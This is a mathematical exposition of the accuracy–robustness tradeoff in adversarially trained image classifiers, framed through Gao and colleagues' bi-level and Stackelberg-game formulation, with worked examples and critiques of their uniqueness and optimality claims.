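# The accuracy–robustness tradeoff as a bi-level optimisation problem, and when deep networks must face it

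## Clean loss, robust loss and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, and a small, deliberately chosen change to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them return the wrong label. Researchers can train networks to withstand such changes, but this training usually makes them less accurate on unaltered pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, after ordinary training, and 87.3% after training the same design for robustness. In slides for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev makes the stronger claim that it is impossible to maximise accuracy and adversarial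 robustness together.

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, treat the tradeoff as an optimisation problem. They ask how accurate the best network can be on unaltered inputs, among all networks that are as robust as possible. The answer depends a good deal on how we define "accurate" and "robust", and the literature uses several definitions of each.

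A network's input is a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually between 0 and 1. The network outputs a list of scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the logits, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters (the weights and biases that training adjusts), and let $y$ be the correct label. The hypothesis class is the set of all networks that a fixed architecture can express within its parameter bounds. Gao and colleagues take networks of a given width and depth and require each parameter to lie between $-E$ and $E$ for some fixed $E$. Without this bound, a best network may not exist.

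NIST (2025) uses "adversarial example" to mean a test input that an attacker has modified to change the model's prediction while keeping the input similar to the original. The attack takes place once the model is in use and leaves the training data unchanged. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a little noise is added. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a large image network with even smaller changes, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

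To study this mathematically one has to say which changes the attacker may make. The usual answer is a ball around the input,

$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon\},$$

where the attack radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed change in a stated norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, so every pixel may move, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. A radius means little until one knows the norm. For CIFAR-10 a common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$ in $\ell_\infty$. Each image there has $32\times32\times3 = 3072$ numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of $\ell_2$ length $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$. Nor can the radius grow indefinitely. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture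 into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can label that correctly for every class at once.

### Averages over a sample and over a distribution

Let $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$ be some measure of how bad the network's output is when the correct label is $y$. Clean loss is the average of $\ell$ on unaltered inputs. Over a finite training set $T$ of $N$ labelled examples, and over the distribution $\mathcal D$ from which such examples come, it is

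$$C_T(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i), \qquad C_{\mathcal D}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Robust loss replaces the loss at each input with the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it:

$$R_T(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{x'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i), \qquad R_{\mathcal D}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y).$$

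The definition keeps the label $y$ fixed while the input changes, so it assumes that no change within the radius alters the image's correct label.

Some papers switch between the sample and distribution versions of the losses. Mądry and colleagues state their objective as an expectation but, as they must, train on a finite set. Gao and colleagues define both losses over a distribution but prove some of their results for a finite sample. The difference matters for the tradeoff. A training set is a fixed list of points, and if differently labelled points are far enough apart, a flexible network might fit every point together with its surrounding ball. That doesn't guarantee it will classify pictures outside the list correctly. The distribution may also place cats and dogs arbitrarily close together even if the sample contains no close pair, and then every classifier must make some robust mistakes.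 So a theorem that there is no tradeoff for $T$ and a theorem that there is one for $\mathcal D$ can both be right.

### Mistakes, cross-entropy and margin

The formulas do not specify $\ell$. The most natural choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With it, clean loss becomes clean error, the share of mistakes on unaltered inputs, and robust loss becomes robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change causes a mistake. A tie for the largest logit counts as a mistake here, as it does in the loss of Gao and colleagues. The 0–1 loss is impractical for training because it is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient does not show which way to move the parameters. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) also note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimising it is NP-hard in general, even when the attack radius is zero.

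Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a continuous function that stands in for the count of mistakes. The standard one is cross-entropy. Writing $z$ for the vector of logits,

$$\ell_{\text{ce}}(z,y)=\ln\Big(\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big)-z_y .$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, once the softmax function has turned logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The Carlini–Wagner margin loss is simpler, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one:

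$$\ell_{\text{cw}}(z,y)=\max_{j\ne y} z_j - z_y .$$

This loss is negative when the network is right and zero or positive when it is wrong. Carlini and Wagner designed their version for an attacker who minimises the loss to give a chosen wrong label the highest score. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives this version with a cut-off at $-\kappa$, so the attacker stops gaining once the chosen label leads by $\kappa$. Gao and colleagues instead measure the margin against the correct label, with no cut-off, so the attacker tries to raise the loss and the network's designer tries to lower it.

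Here are all three losses for one picture of a cat. The logits are invented, and for simplicity the attacker has only two possible changes, A and B.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | 0–1 loss | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 0 | 0.35 | −1.0 |
| Change A | 1.2, 1.5, −0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.3 |
| Change B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 1.03 | −0.1 |

Change A makes the network classify the cat as a dog. Change B leaves the predicted label correct, but it halves the cat logit and raises the truck logit until the cat, dog and truck logits are nearly equal, which gives a higher cross-entropy than A. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose B and fail to cause a mistake, even though A would have caused one. The margin loss avoids this problem at a single input because its sign determines whether the network makes a mistake. Its maximum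 over the ball is therefore negative exactly when the network withstands every allowed change.

Minimising the average of a surrogate loss can give a different solution from minimising the number of mistakes. Suppose one network has worst-case margin losses of −5 and 1 on two inputs, while another has −1 on both. The averages are −2 and −1, so the first network has the lower robust margin loss, but it is the only one that makes a mistake. Its high confidence on the first input outweighs its mistake on the second in the average.

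The surrogates also give a reason for the parameter bound $E$. By scaling up its last layer, a network can multiply the logits of the unaltered cat by ten. The label doesn't change, but cross-entropy drops from 0.35 to about 0.00005 and the margin loss from −1 to −10. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, further scaling always lowers the loss, so no network attains a minimum. With bounded parameters and a continuous loss, a minimum exists, as Gao and colleagues prove for the robust loss.

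### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means choosing the parameters that minimise the robust loss. Over a training set, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\; \max_{x'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)} \ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i).$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker takes the network as given and finds the allowed version of each example that has the highest loss. The designer chooses the network to make these worst-case losses as small as possible, which is the outer minimisation.

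The inner problem has no known closed-form solution for a deep network, but it has one when the loss is linear in the input. If the gradient is $g$, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. This sum can be large even when each change is tiny, because the input has many coordinates. The fast gradient sign method takes this single step. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, it cut the accuracy of a conventionally trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 99.2% to 6.4% at a radius of 0.3.

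Real networks are curved, so it is better to take several small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent does this:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, this means clipping each pixel to within the radius of its original value. For example, with radius 0.03 and step size 0.02, a pixel that starts at its original value of 0.50 goes to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which the projection clips to 0.53. The search usually begins at a random point in the ball. Cevher (2024) notes in *Mathematics of Data* that the method's name is a misnomer, since the method climbs the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a pixel scale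 of 0 to 255.

To test how close this search comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at many different points, typically about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the final losses clustered tightly and had no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods won't find a much higher loss, though, as they concede, it can't rule out an isolated peak that such methods miss. A longer search with more restarts can still reduce accuracy somewhat further. Their robustly trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Every such figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because a failed attack doesn't show that no attack could succeed.

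The outer problem is also solved approximately. At each training step, the algorithm replaces the examples in a batch with the altered versions it has just found, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at those altered inputs, and updates the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies using that gradient when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the robust training loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The resulting network has low robust loss but need not be an exact minimiser, whereas theorems about adversarial training nearly always concern exact minimisers.

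### Why clean loss never exceeds robust loss

For any one network, clean loss is at most robust loss. The unaltered input $x$ lies in its own ball, at distance zero, so the maximum over the ball is at least the loss at $x$. Averaging over examples preserves the inequality:

$$C_T(\theta)\le R_T(\theta),\qquad C_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\le R_{\mathcal D}(\theta).$$

This holds for any loss function and any radius, provided that both sides use the same data. A network's clean loss on new pictures can still exceed its robust loss on the training set. When the loss is the error rate, the gap between the two sides is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly but would mislabel after some allowed change. For the CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, the strongest attack tried reduced accuracy to 45.8%, so the gap was at least 41.5 percentage points.

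The tradeoff is consistent with the inequality, because the inequality compares two losses of the same network and the tradeoff is between different networks. Lowering a network's robust loss lowers the ceiling on its clean loss, but another network may still have a lower clean loss and a higher robust loss. Zhang and colleagues, who also devised the training method TRADES, give an example in which the input is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive on strips of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has clean error 0, but its robust error is 100%, because a move of at most $\varepsilon$ from any point reaches a strip with the other label. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere is wrong half the time, and perturbing the input never changes its answer, so both its errors are 50%, which is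 the best robust error possible here. Both classifiers satisfy the inequality, but each is optimal on only one of the two errors.

If negative inputs instead lie between 0 and 0.4, positive inputs lie between 0.6 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.05$, a threshold at 0.5 has zero clean error and zero robust error, so it minimises both. The inequality holds here as it did before, but it rules out a tradeoff only when some network has zero robust error, because that network's clean error must then also be zero. Even then, the argument applies only to classification error. Cross-entropy never reaches zero in a class with bounded parameters, and a network that minimises robust cross-entropy may still have higher clean cross-entropy than another network in the class.

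## The bi-level problem and what counts as a tradeoff

Several networks in a class may share the lowest robust loss and still differ on unaltered inputs. The objective of adversarial training doesn't distinguish between them, because clean loss appears nowhere in it. Gao and colleagues ask whether one can make such a network more accurate without giving up any robustness, and they write the question as a problem with two levels. Let $\Theta=[-E,E]^K$ be the box of allowed parameters, where $K$ is the number of weights and biases. Let $C$ and $R$ be the clean and robust loss, both over the same training set or both over the same distribution. The problem, their equation (24), is then

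$$\min_{\theta\in S} C(\theta),\qquad\text{where}\qquad S=\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta\in\Theta} R(\theta).$$

Here argmin means the set of all minimisers, so $S$, the robust solution set, contains every network in the class with the lowest robust loss. The lower level determines $S$, and the upper level minimises the clean loss over $S$.

Both levels optimise over the same variable, $\theta$. Bai, Mordukhovich and colleagues (2026), in *A Proximal Newton Framework with Local Superlinear Convergence for Simple Bilevel Optimization*, call problems of this form "simple". Some authors instead use the word for problems with two variables in which the upper one affects the lower objective but not the lower constraints (*Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, 2026). Neither use means that the problem is easy. A solver for the one-variable problem has no explicit description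 of $S$ and must reach it while also lowering $C$.

The one-variable problem is a lexicographic minimisation, which ranks objectives by strict priority. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) defines this as minimisation in which a later objective counts only among solutions that tie on the earlier ones. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give an example from regression in *Projection-Free Methods for Stochastic Simple Bilevel Optimization with Convex Lower-level Problem*. When there are more parameters than data points, many parameter vectors can fit the training data equally well, and one can choose among them by their loss on a separate validation set. In the problem of Gao and colleagues, robust loss replaces the training loss and clean loss replaces the validation loss.

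### The other meaning of "bi-level"

Many papers that describe adversarial training as bi-level mean something different. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, put the choice of network on the upper level and the attack on the lower one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\,\ell_{\text{tr}}\big(\theta,x+\delta^*(\theta)\big),\qquad \delta^*(\theta)\in\operatorname*{argmin}_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta).$$

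The attacker picks the input change $\delta$ that minimises an attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, and the designer minimises the training loss $\ell_{\text{tr}}$ on the altered inputs. If the attack loss is the training loss with its sign reversed, this is the min–max problem of adversarial training. The formulation is useful because it also allows other attack losses. For example, a popular shortcut that replaces the attacker's search with one signed-gradient step solves a version of the problem with a linearised attack loss.

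Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) also use two different objectives in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, because they found that the usual surrogate losses void any guarantee of robustness. With the cat picture in the previous section, for example, an attacker who maximised cross-entropy missed the one change that would have caused a mistake. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) still puts the model's parameters at the upper level and the adversarial examples at the lower level.

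That kind of bi-level problem does not include clean loss. Gao and colleagues make clean loss the upper level and the entire min–max problem the lower level, so their full problem nests three optimisations. The innermost finds the worst change to each input, the middle finds the networks that do best against those changes, and the outermost picks the most accurate of these networks. From here on, "bi-level" refers only to Gao and colleagues' formulation.

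### The game on the lower level

Gao and colleagues describe the lower level as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before replying. Here the leader is the classifier's designer, who picks $\theta$ from the box. The follower is the adversary, who sees the finished network and picks a function $A$ that assigns to each input $x$ a change $A(x)$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. The payoff is the average loss on the altered inputs,

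$$\varphi(\theta,A)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+A(x)),y\big),$$

which the designer wants low and the adversary wants high. Opposed interests make this a special case. In bi-level problems generally, as Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, the leader and the follower may have unrelated objectives.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair $(\theta^*,A^*)$ in which $\theta^*$ minimises the payoff after the adversary's best reply, and $A^*$ is a best reply to $\theta^*$. Gao and colleagues prove that one exists and that its network solves the adversarial training problem. Changing one input doesn't affect the loss at another, so the adversary does best by finding the worst change for each input separately. The payoff after a best reply is then $\max_A\varphi(\theta,A)=R(\theta)$, and a designer who anticipates this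 minimises $R$. If the adversary has several best replies, it doesn't matter which one it picks, because they all give the same payoff.

The result needs two qualifications. First, it covers only parameters in the box, whereas Gao and colleagues first state adversarial training over all real parameters. Second, their adversary sees the input but not its label. If the same blurry picture can be labelled either cat or dog, the worst change for one label may not be the worst for the other, so a single $A(x)$ may not achieve both. The adversary's best average can then fall below $R(\theta)$. The two are equal if each input has only one possible label. They are also equal on a training set, where Gao and colleagues let the adversary choose a change for each labelled example.

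Earlier work mostly had the two players move at the same time and looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Gao and colleagues object that for networks of a fixed design such an equilibrium generally doesn't exist unless the players may randomise. They give a small example of why the order matters. Suppose the designer picks a row of this table to make the payoff small, and the adversary picks a column to make it large. (They use a general number between 0 and 1 where the table has ½.)

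| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −½ |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 |

If the designer moves first, the adversary can answer either row with a payoff of 0. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is column 2, and the designer answers with row 1, for a payoff of −½. If both move at once and randomise, the average payoff is −⅓. Moving first therefore hurts the designer in this game, and Gao and colleagues prove that it never helps on a training set. Having the designer move first is still the right order for a network that an attacker can study after its release.

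They also claim that, with the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, the equilibrium network has the least robust error in its class, and Gao, Yu and Liu (2023) repeat this in *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning*. A linear classifier shows that the claim is not true in general. Let the inputs 0.1, 0.3 and 1 be equally likely, with labels negative, positive and positive, and let $\varepsilon=0.05$. The classifier predicts "positive" when $wx+b>0$, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. Its average robust margin loss is $(-1.2w-b+0.15|w|)/3$, which is smallest at $w=b=1$. That classifier predicts "positive" on all three inputs, so its robust error is one third. Taking $w=1$ and $b=-0.2$ gives a higher margin loss but a robust error of zero.

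The proof correctly shows that, against a fixed network, an attack that maximises margin loss causes a mistake whenever one is possible. It also relies on the network with the lowest average margin loss making the fewest mistakes, which is not always true. The robust solution sets for margin loss and robust error can therefore contain different networks, so any claim about a tradeoff has to specify which set it uses.

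### When a solution exists

The bi-level problem makes sense only if the lower level has a minimiser. The box guarantees one when the loss is continuous. Gao and colleagues show that, for parameters in the box, the logits stay bounded and change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in $\theta$, with the same multiple for every altered input. So a small enough change in $\theta$ changes the loss at every altered input by less than any chosen $\eta$. The largest loss in each ball then changes by at most $\eta$, as does the average of these largest losses over the data, so $R$ is continuous. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set attains its minimum, so $S$ isn't empty.

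The same argument works for the upper level. If a sequence of networks in $S$ converges, its limit has the same robust loss by continuity, so it also belongs to $S$. $S$ is therefore closed, and it is bounded because it lies in the box, so the clean loss attains a minimum on it. Cao and colleagues use this last step for convex lower-level problems, but it doesn't need convexity, so it also applies to robust training of deep networks, which isn't a convex problem.

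Without the box, cross-entropy can leave $S$ empty. Take two training points, $x=-1$ with a negative label and $x=1$ with a positive one, and an attack radius of 0.5. Let the network have a single weight $w$ and give logits $0$ for negative and $wx$ for positive. For positive $w$, the adversary does best by moving each point 0.5 towards zero, and the two losses are

$$R(w)=\ln\big(1+e^{-w/2}\big),\qquad C(w)=\ln\big(1+e^{-w}\big).$$

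Robust loss falls towards zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it, so no $w$ is a minimiser and the upper-level problem has no feasible points. If we require $|w|\le 10$, the solution is $w=10$, with a robust loss of about 0.0067 and a clean loss of about 0.00005. This weight minimises both losses, so there is no tradeoff. A minimiser may exist even without a bound on the weights if the network can't avoid getting some example wrong, because large weights then make the loss on that example large.

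With $N$ training examples, the clean and robust errors can only be $0, 1/N, 2/N$ and so on up to 1. Some network must therefore attain the lowest value that occurs, even though counts of mistakes aren't continuous. This is true whether or not the parameters are bounded.

### The accuracy cost and the spread

Gao and colleagues set up the problem without defining a number for the size of the tradeoff. A natural one is the difference between the clean loss of the bi-level solution and the least clean loss in the whole class:

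$$\text{accuracy cost}=\min_{\theta\in S}C(\theta)-\min_{\theta\in\Theta}C(\theta).$$

This difference can't be negative, because $S$ is a subset of $\Theta$. We say a tradeoff exists when it is positive. Clean error can replace clean loss if both terms use the same measure and the same data.

The accuracy gap, which is the least clean loss in $S$ minus the least in the whole class, is zero exactly when some network minimises both the clean and robust losses. Suppose first that $\theta'$ minimises both. Then $\theta'$ is in $S$ and its clean loss is the least in the class, so the two minima are equal and the gap is zero. Now suppose that the gap is zero, and let $\theta_o$ be the bi-level solution. It minimises robust loss because it is in $S$, and its clean loss equals the least in the class, so it minimises both. This second direction relies on the existence argument because it assumes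 that a bi-level solution exists.

Ordinary adversarial training, even if it finds an exact minimiser of robust loss, need not find the bi-level solution. It may return any network in $S$, depending on the random starting parameters, the order of the examples and other details of the training run. The possible range of clean loss is

$$\text{spread}=\max_{\theta\in S}C(\theta)-\min_{\theta\in S}C(\theta).$$

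For a network $\hat\theta$ in $S$, the total loss of accuracy is the accuracy cost plus $C(\hat\theta)-\min_{\theta\in S} C(\theta)$. The second term lies between zero and the spread, and it is the only part that a better choice within $S$ can remove. If $S$ contains a single network, the spread is zero and the upper level has no effect.

The same ambiguity arises throughout bi-level optimisation. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that when the lower problem has several solutions, the upper-level decision-maker doesn't know which one the lower-level decision-maker will pick. The optimistic convention, which *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) adopts, assumes the solution that is best for the upper objective. The pessimistic convention assumes the worst, and has had less attention according to *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026).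 *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) defines the two values as the infimum and supremum of the upper objective over the lower solution set. When the two levels have separate variables, the upper-level decision-maker can still choose the upper variable to make the worst case less bad. Here the only variable is $\theta$, so the pessimistic version leaves nothing to decide and gives the worst clean loss in $S$. Gao and colleagues' problem is the optimistic version, which gives the best clean loss in $S$.

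Suppose a class contains just four networks, with these invented error rates:

| Network | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 60% |
| 2 | 9% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% |

The lowest robust error is 40%, so the robust solution set consists of Networks 2 and 3. Network 2 is the bi-level solution because its clean error is 9%, compared with 12% for Network 3. The lowest clean error in the class is Network 1's 4%, so the accuracy cost is 9 − 4 = 5 percentage points. The spread in clean error within the robust solution set is 12 − 9 = 3 points. Exact adversarial training, with robust error as the objective, could return either Network 2 or Network 3, so the resulting clean error would be 5 or 8 points above the lowest in the class.

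The table also shows why room for improvement within $S$ doesn't rule out a tradeoff. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff doesn't hold on a training set because one can still improve accuracy among networks with the largest adversarial accuracy. But a designer who switches from Network 3 to Network 2 gains 3 points of accuracy without losing robustness, and is still 5 points short of Network 1. Their conclusion requires an accuracy cost of zero, which a positive spread doesn't imply.

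How much accuracy we must give up for robustness also depends on the class of networks. If we remove Networks 1 and 4, we give up none, although the robust networks are no better than before. A class can therefore have no tradeoff simply because it contains no very accurate networks.

For the same reasons, we can't work out how much accuracy robustness requires us to give up by comparing two trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training, but neither network is necessarily an exact minimiser, and the figures are for test images. Some measured drops are clearly avoidable. At a radius of 16/255 on the same dataset, an earlier fast training method gave 58.3% clean accuracy and 18.0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The method that Zhang and colleagues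 derived from their bi-level view of the attack gave 68.2% and 18.8% with the same architecture. Nearly ten points of the earlier method's clean error were therefore unnecessary for its level of robustness.

### Strict priority and its reverse

Network 4 has 3 points less clean error than Network 2 and only 1 point more robust error, so many designers would prefer it. The bi-level problem excludes it, because under strict priority no gain in clean accuracy can make up for even a small loss of robustness. Strict priority would suit a designer who expects an attack on almost every input. If an attacker alters a share $p$ of inputs in the worst possible way, Network 2 makes fewer mistakes than Network 4 only when $p$ is above three quarters. A weighted sum of the two losses would let the designer choose how much clean accuracy counts relative to robustness.

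Strict priority also makes the answer sensitive to tiny differences in robust loss. If we allow networks within 1 point of the lowest robust error, Network 4 becomes eligible and the drop in accuracy shrinks from 5 points to 2. If Network 4's robust error were 40.001%, a tolerance of 0.001 points would have the same effect. Some tolerance is unavoidable in practice, since no training method finds the exact minimum for a deep network. Cao and colleagues define an approximate solution as one whose lower-level loss is within one tolerance of the minimum and whose upper-level loss is within another of the bi-level optimum. Such a solution may lie slightly outside $S$, and its upper-level loss can then be lower than that of the true bi-level solution, as Network 4's clean error is. An approximate solver may therefore reach a low clean loss by giving up a little robustness.

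One could also reverse the priority and look for the most robust network among the most accurate ones:

$$\min_{\theta\in M}R(\theta),\qquad\text{where}\qquad M=\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta\in\Theta}C(\theta).$$

In the table, $M$ contains only Network 1. Its robust error is 20 points above the lowest in the class, so requiring the best clean accuracy raises robust error by 20 points, while requiring the best robustness raises clean error by 5 points. A tradeoff exists in one problem exactly when it exists in the other, because each increase is zero exactly when $S$ and $M$ share a network. If many networks in the class fit a training set without a mistake, $M$ for clean error on that set contains all of them. Ordinary training then does not select among them by robustness, just as adversarial training does not select among the networks in $S$ by clean accuracy.

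## How much accuracy can be gained among equally robust networks

The upper level of the bi-level problem is useful only if the networks in the robust solution set $S$ differ on unaltered inputs. Gao and colleagues reach different conclusions about this depending on how the lower level measures robustness. If it uses the margin loss, they argue that $S$ normally contains a single network, so there is no accuracy to gain. If it counts robust mistakes on a finite training set, they prove that $S$ contains a whole region of parameter space, and they infer that one can improve accuracy without reducing robustness. Their arguments don't fully support either conclusion.

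### Is the margin-loss solution unique?

The argument for a single solution starts from the attacker's problem. In a fixed ReLU network, each neuron outputs $\max(0,z)$ when its weighted input is $z$, so the margin loss is piecewise linear in the input. Over the ball around a training input, the loss reaches its maximum at a corner where several linear pieces meet, or where an edge between pieces meets the surface of the ball. Two such points have exactly the same loss only by coincidence, so for typical parameters the attacker has one best change to each input. Gao and colleagues infer that the best parameters are typically unique too.

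That doesn't follow, because the number of best attacks on one network tells us nothing about how many networks tie for the lowest robust loss. Suppose the input 0 has a negative label, the input 1 has a positive one, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. The classifier predicts "positive" when its score $wx+b$ is above zero, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. The margin loss is the score itself for the negative input and minus the score for the positive one. Whenever $w$ isn't zero, the attacker has exactly one best change to each input. The average robust margin loss is

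$$\frac{0.6|w|-w}{2}.$$

The bias $b$ cancels because it raises one loss by as much as it lowers the other, so $w=1$ is optimal with any $b$ from −1 to 1. With $b=-0.5$ the classifier gets both unaltered inputs right, but with $b=0.5$ it gets the negative one wrong. These two solutions have the same robust margin loss but clean errors of 0 and 50%.

Their clean margin loss is the same, however (−0.5), so there would still be nothing to gain if the upper level also used the margin loss. A second example removes that restriction. Let the score be

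$$f(x)=2+x+v\max(0,\,x+0.5),$$

where $v$, between −1 and 1, is the only weight we train. The data are a single input, 0, with a positive label, and $\varepsilon=1$. The attacker's one best move is always to $x=-1$, where the neuron is off and the score is 1, so the robust margin loss is −1 for every $v$. The score at the unaltered input is $2+v/2$, so the clean margin loss can be anything from −1.5 to −2.5. Robust loss depends on the network only at the worst point in each ball, and a weight with no effect there can lower the clean loss for free. In a real network all the weights are trainable, and it is unclear how often this freedom remains at the minimum. But a unique attack doesn't rule it out.

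The appeal to typical parameters is also doubtful, because the minimiser of a worst-case loss is often an atypical point. For example, if an attacker picks the larger of $\theta$ and $-\theta$, the designer's loss is $|\theta|$. The attacker has a single best choice everywhere except at $\theta=0$, where this loss is smallest.

ReLU networks also have symmetries that normally rule out a unique parameter vector. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. A layer of ten different neurons therefore has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and if one lies in the box of allowed parameters, they all do. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ also leaves the output unchanged, since $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$. This gives a continuous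 family of solutions unless the bounds on the weights prevent this rescaling.

These symmetric copies compute the same function, so they have the same clean loss. They show that the parameters aren't unique, but not that accuracy could improve. Gao and colleagues' conclusion would follow if every network in $S$ had the same clean loss, but the remark about attacks doesn't establish that either.

### A region of equally robust networks

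To count robust mistakes, Gao and colleagues use a loss of −1 when the network classifies an example correctly throughout its ball and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is minus the robust accuracy. Their Proposition 5.1 states that if a network $\theta^*$ has the highest robust accuracy on a finite training set, then every network within some distance $\nu>0$ of it has the same robust accuracy.

The proof goes through the training examples one at a time. Let

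$$m_i(\theta)=\max_{x'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)}\ell_{\text{cw}}(f_\theta(x'),y_i)$$

be the worst margin loss on example $i$. If $m_i(\theta^*)$ is negative, the network withstands every allowed change to that example, and by continuity it still does after a small enough change in the parameters. If $m_i(\theta^*)$ is positive, some altered input causes a mistake, and that same input still causes one after a small change. (The proof defines its set of successful attacks with the inequality the wrong way round, but this slip is harmless.) The smallest of the distances for the separate examples serves as $\nu$.

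Their continuity bounds also give an explicit distance. Suppose that moving the parameters by $d$ changes the logits by at most $\Delta d$. The margin loss then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta d$, so example $i$ keeps its status as long as

$$d<\frac{|m_i(\theta^*)|}{\sqrt2\,\Delta}.$$

This leaves the case $m_i(\theta^*)=0$, in which two logits tie at the worst altered input. A tie requires the parameters to satisfy an equation. Gao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the parameters of a trained network "are random values", which would satisfy such an equation with probability zero. They argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, starts at a random point and probably stops at a random point near a minimum or a saddle. But the proposition concerns an exact optimum, and a random point near an optimum may not itself be optimal.

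The proposition doesn't need this assumption. $\theta^*$ classifies some examples correctly throughout their balls, and any network close enough to $\theta^*$ does the same for all of those examples, so its robust accuracy is at least as high. It can't be higher, because $\theta^*$ has the highest robust accuracy in the class, so the two are equal whatever happens to the tied examples.

Gao and colleagues also assume that the neighbouring networks lie inside the parameter box, which may be false if $\theta^*$ is on the boundary. This is also easy to fix, by multiplying the weights in layer $l$ by $c$ and the biases by $c^l$, for some $c$ slightly below 1. In a ReLU network with $D$ layers, this multiplies every logit by $c^D$, so no prediction changes, and it moves all the parameters strictly inside the box. So $S$ always contains a full-dimensional region when the lower level counts robust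 mistakes on a training set.

### Lower clean loss without fewer clean mistakes

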